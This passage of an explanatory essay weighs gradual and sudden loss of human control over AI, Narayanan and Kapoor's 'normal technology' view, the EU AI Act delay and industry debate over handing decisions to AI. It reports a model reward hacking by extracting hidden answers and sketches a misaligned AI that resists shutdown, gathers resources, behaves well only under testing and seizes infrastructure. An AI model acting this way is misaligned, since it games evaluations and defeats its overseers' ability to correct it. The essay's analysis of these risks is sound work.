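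The cultural measures include the share of popular content that people create, how many people have close relationships with AI, and how well AI can persuade. Researchers have good data on persuasion, including from the contests with champion debaters. Surveys have begun to cover relationships. A Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33% had used AI as a companion, according to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). The share of human-made content is harder to measure because creators often don't disclose their use of AI and detection software is unreliable.

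The proposals for politics are to track how complex laws become, how much AI contributes to policy, courts and policing, and whether elections and similar mechanisms still affect outcomes. The words in a law are easy to count, and political scientists rate the quality of countries' elections every year. But a country could hold fair elections while its politicians relied on AI for nearly every decision.

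Most of these measures show how much AI participates, not how much influence people have lost. A judge who drafts every ruling with AI but often rejects its reasoning is still in control. A judge who types every word but always follows the AI's recommendation has lost control, though a count of AI-drafted rulings wouldn't show it. Kulveit and colleagues recognize this problem and list it among the questions for research.

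The central claim, that losses spread from one part of society to another, could also be tested directly. If it is true, countries where labor's share of income falls fastest should later become less responsive to their voters. Separating this effect from other causes of democratic decline would take many years of data from many countries, and by then the problem might be hard to reverse.

### Sudden loss of control

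Many AI safety researchers worry more about a faster route to losing control, in which an AI with aims of its own outmatches the people overseeing it. They reason that because developers train a model by rewarding results, they can't be sure what it has learned to pursue. When GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden answers instead of doing METR's tasks, it was reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended work.

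A model with the wrong aim would usually have reason to avoid being corrected. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more money and computing power, and a model can't achieve its aim after it is switched off. If the model could also recognize tests, it might behave well until its overseers could no longer stop it. AI that speeds up AI research would give overseers less time to notice the problem.

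Some people think humans could soon lose control of AI. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), an OpenAI board member described how reward hacking could lead to human extinction and warned that an AI takeover could be months away. In *AI #195*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that AI capable of overthrowing governments might arrive within a year if trends continued, but also might not.

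The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated a more than 10% risk of extinction within a decade, while judging current models low-risk. Together, these judgments imply that most of the danger lies in later years, when models are more capable, rather than being spread evenly at about 1% a year. The estimate deserves attention because Hubinger works on preventing this outcome and sees the models closely. However, it can't be checked against past cases, and other experts with similar knowledge disagree.

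The two routes call for different precautions. Tests for deception or sabotage might reveal an AI with dangerous aims, but they wouldn't detect gradual disempowerment, in which an obedient AI helps a company replace its staff and lobby against taxes that would support the people who lost their jobs. The routes could also combine, because an AI with hostile aims would find it much easier to seize a power grid or an army that already ran without people.

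### The case that AI is a normal technology

The main opposing view comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world but remained tools. They think people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

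Narayanan and Kapoor first argue that capability is different from power. Modern people are biologically much like their prehistoric ancestors but can do far more because they have better tools, knowledge and institutions. An AI that devises a brilliant plan still needs money, equipment and permission to carry it out, and people can withhold all three. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor use this distinction to reject the idea that human labor will become superfluous.

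AI should be compared with people who have AI, since people can use whatever it can do. People can still control a machine even when they add nothing to its performance. In chess, people eventually stopped improving on the engines' moves, but the player still decides whether to enter the tournament, which engine to use and when to switch it off.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that society will change slowly, over decades. Researchers first have to invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, and customers have to reorganize their work around them. They expect the last stage to take especially long where mistakes are dangerous. This fits the small effects on pay and hours in Denmark better than it fits the Pentagon's rapid adoption of Maven. Adoption seems fastest where competition is strongest, as Kulveit and colleagues would predict.

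People can control something more intelligent than they are. A company can let an AI agent prepare payments without giving it the password to send them, or it can block any payment over $1,000. These limits work even if no one can follow the agent's reasoning. Similar tools include audits, activity logs and automatic shut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of control to make up a growing share of people's jobs.

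These arguments are stronger against sudden loss of control than against gradual disempowerment. An AI that has to seize power may well fail because it lacks money and permission. But if companies and governments give it both because it does good work, the distinction between capability and power offers much less protection. For example, a manager might raise an AI's $1,000 spending limit because approvals are slowing everyone down.

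### Testing their prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor made their view testable by predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at two tasks. The first was forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly against teams of people with simple automated tools. The second was persuading people to act against their own interests. They reasoned that chance plays a large part in both, and that skilled people may already be close to the best possible performance.

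The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares ten of its professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero means that they did equally well:

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
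| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Metaculus scores forecasts on a logarithmic scale. The bots would score −20 if they gave a 49% chance to events that happened and the professionals gave them 60%. They would score −0.26 if they gave those events almost 60% too. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the latest one about 94% of the time.

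The gap was widest in the quarter when the essay appeared and had almost vanished a year later. The best individuals are still people, as four of the ten professionals beat every bot. Choosing the right bots also matters, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

Other evidence suggests that AI has roughly caught up. According to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in July that AI had probably matched skilled forecasters on the institute's own test. By August, AI held five of the top ten places, including first, in a Metaculus tournament open to both humans and AI. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

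The claims of large profits are less convincing. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) includes a startup founder's claim that an AI turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. A gambler with no skill who kept staking everything at fair odds would have about a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing as well. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for any one trader's success, but a more plausible one for the best result among a great many traders.

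The forecasting prediction has held, though narrowly, since AI has caught up with trained people without clearly passing them. If people are near the limit of what anyone can predict, the bots' scores should now level off around zero. If the bots instead pull well ahead in the next few seasons, the limit was higher than Narayanan and Kapoor thought. Researchers could test their broader claim by letting the professionals see the bots' forecasts before making their own.

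The persuasion prediction looks weaker. AI beat champion debaters at changing opinions and raised about three times as much for charity as professional canvassers. Neither result strictly refutes the prediction, because giving away part of a £1 bonus barely goes against a person's interests. But the prediction was based on the idea that skilled people are already close to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be. That doesn't hold for written persuasion, since AI did much better by writing more and faster.

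Both authors have since changed their emphasis but kept their main thesis. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they conceded that they should have been clearer about the need to prepare for diffuse harms as well as catastrophes. Gradual disempowerment would be a diffuse harm. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to AI researchers in July, Narayanan defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. Even then, Narayanan argued, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

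By November, they were founding a research organization to study such questions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They still think institutions will set the pace of social change, but say those institutions need serious reform. So the disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is smaller than the essay's title suggests and depends largely on whether institutions can reform in time.

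### A test of whether institutions keep pace

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is one of the most ambitious attempts to keep people in charge of important decisions. Its "high-risk" category includes systems that screen job applicants or assess people for loans. The Act requires that people overseeing such a system be able to override or reverse its output, and it explicitly instructs them to watch for automation bias. The bank manager who couldn't overturn a wrongly refused loan is close to the case these rules are meant to address. The Act does not cover military systems such as Maven.

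Most of these duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The later date applies to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

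There is a good case for the delay. The technical standards for how companies should comply were late, and several governments had not yet appointed the authorities to enforce the rules. A company can easily put an employee in front of a screen and call it human oversight. Green's survey of oversight policies found that people largely can't do what such rules require of them, so it may be better to wait for standards that require proof that overseers catch mistakes. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about slow adoption, a 16-month delay will also do fairly little harm.

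The 16-month delay does more harm if AI keeps improving at its recent pace. Time horizons would grow about 13-fold in that time at METR's doubling time of 131 days. Employers and banks already use these systems, and people they wrongly reject will have to wait longer for the new protections. The original Act also exempted many systems in use before the deadline unless their makers changed them significantly. If a similar exemption applies, a later deadline would leave more systems outside the rules.

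The same amendment shows that legislators can act faster on a narrow problem. It banned apps that create fake nude images of people, and the ban began to apply on December 2, 2026, about four months after the amendment took effect. The harm is obvious and the rule needs few technical standards, whereas effective oversight is hard even to define. One postponement is weak evidence that institutions can't keep up, though a second one after the standards were ready would be much stronger evidence.

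### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Laws can require people to stay in charge of AI, but some people who build it doubt that humans will, or always should. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported in November 2026 that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The report relied on people familiar with internal discussions and did not give the number of employees who held this view.

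Supporters of handing decisions to AI argue that once it is demonstrably better at curing diseases or preventing disasters, more people will die if humans refuse to let it decide. They point to self-driving cars. If these cars crash less than human drivers, insisting on a human driver means accepting avoidable deaths.

Executives at rival companies objected. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, had criticized an assumption he described as widespread in the industry, that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. He said in an earlier lecture that the view was a consensus "because people share the intuition that it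 is inevitable" (The Harvard Crimson, 2026, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports that to one employee of a leading AI company, rule by a benevolent AI was not the preferred outcome but seemed unavoidable and better than everyone dying.

In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Amodei distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a particular task from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He would still consider slowing or stopping the automation of tasks if it threatened severe job losses or let AI develop its successors without adequate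 supervision. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks. In February, as Mills reported, he had said that people would want to leave "life-critical" decisions to AI. That is consistent with the distinction, since emergency braking is a task. An essay he wrote in 2024 is harder to reconcile with it, because it suggested, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps guided by human values. Distributing resources is a large part of governing. But Axios also reported Amodei saying that there will be many cases in which people should stay in charge even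 if they make worse decisions.

Everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest. Anthropic had gone public a week earlier, its rivals compete for the same customers, and all of them are automating longer and more complex tasks. Amodei's criticism seems fair on that point.

His distinction is useful for a single decision but fails when there are many. Deciding one person's claim for disability benefits is a task. An AI that decides every claim also settles, case by case, how much pain counts as a disability and whose account to believe, and so determines much of what the law means in practice. This could happen without anyone voting to let AI govern, because each step could pass as the automation of a task. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence in this way.

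### Whether people can take a job back

Handing over a task to AI is less dangerous if people can take it back. One measure of whether they can is *recovery time*, how long they would need to resume the task at an acceptable standard without the AI.

Suppose an AI decides 10,000 benefit claims a week, and the remaining staff could decide 2,000. If the office switched the AI off, 8,000 claims would pile up in the first week. If each caseworker can decide 50 claims a week, the office would need 160 more caseworkers to keep up. If they take six months to hire and train, the recovery time is at least six months. A minister would have the legal power to stop the AI immediately but couldn't use that power without leaving thousands of people unpaid.

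The office can test its estimate by working without AI in one region for a randomly chosen week, with extra staff on call to protect claimants. It should repeat the test every year, because recovery time will grow as experienced staff retire. Governments could require such drills first for functions people can't go long without, such as payments, power and hospitals. If several of these functions rely on the same AI company, the drill should withdraw AI from all of them at once, because plans that rely on the same emergency staff will fail when every office needs those staff at the same time.
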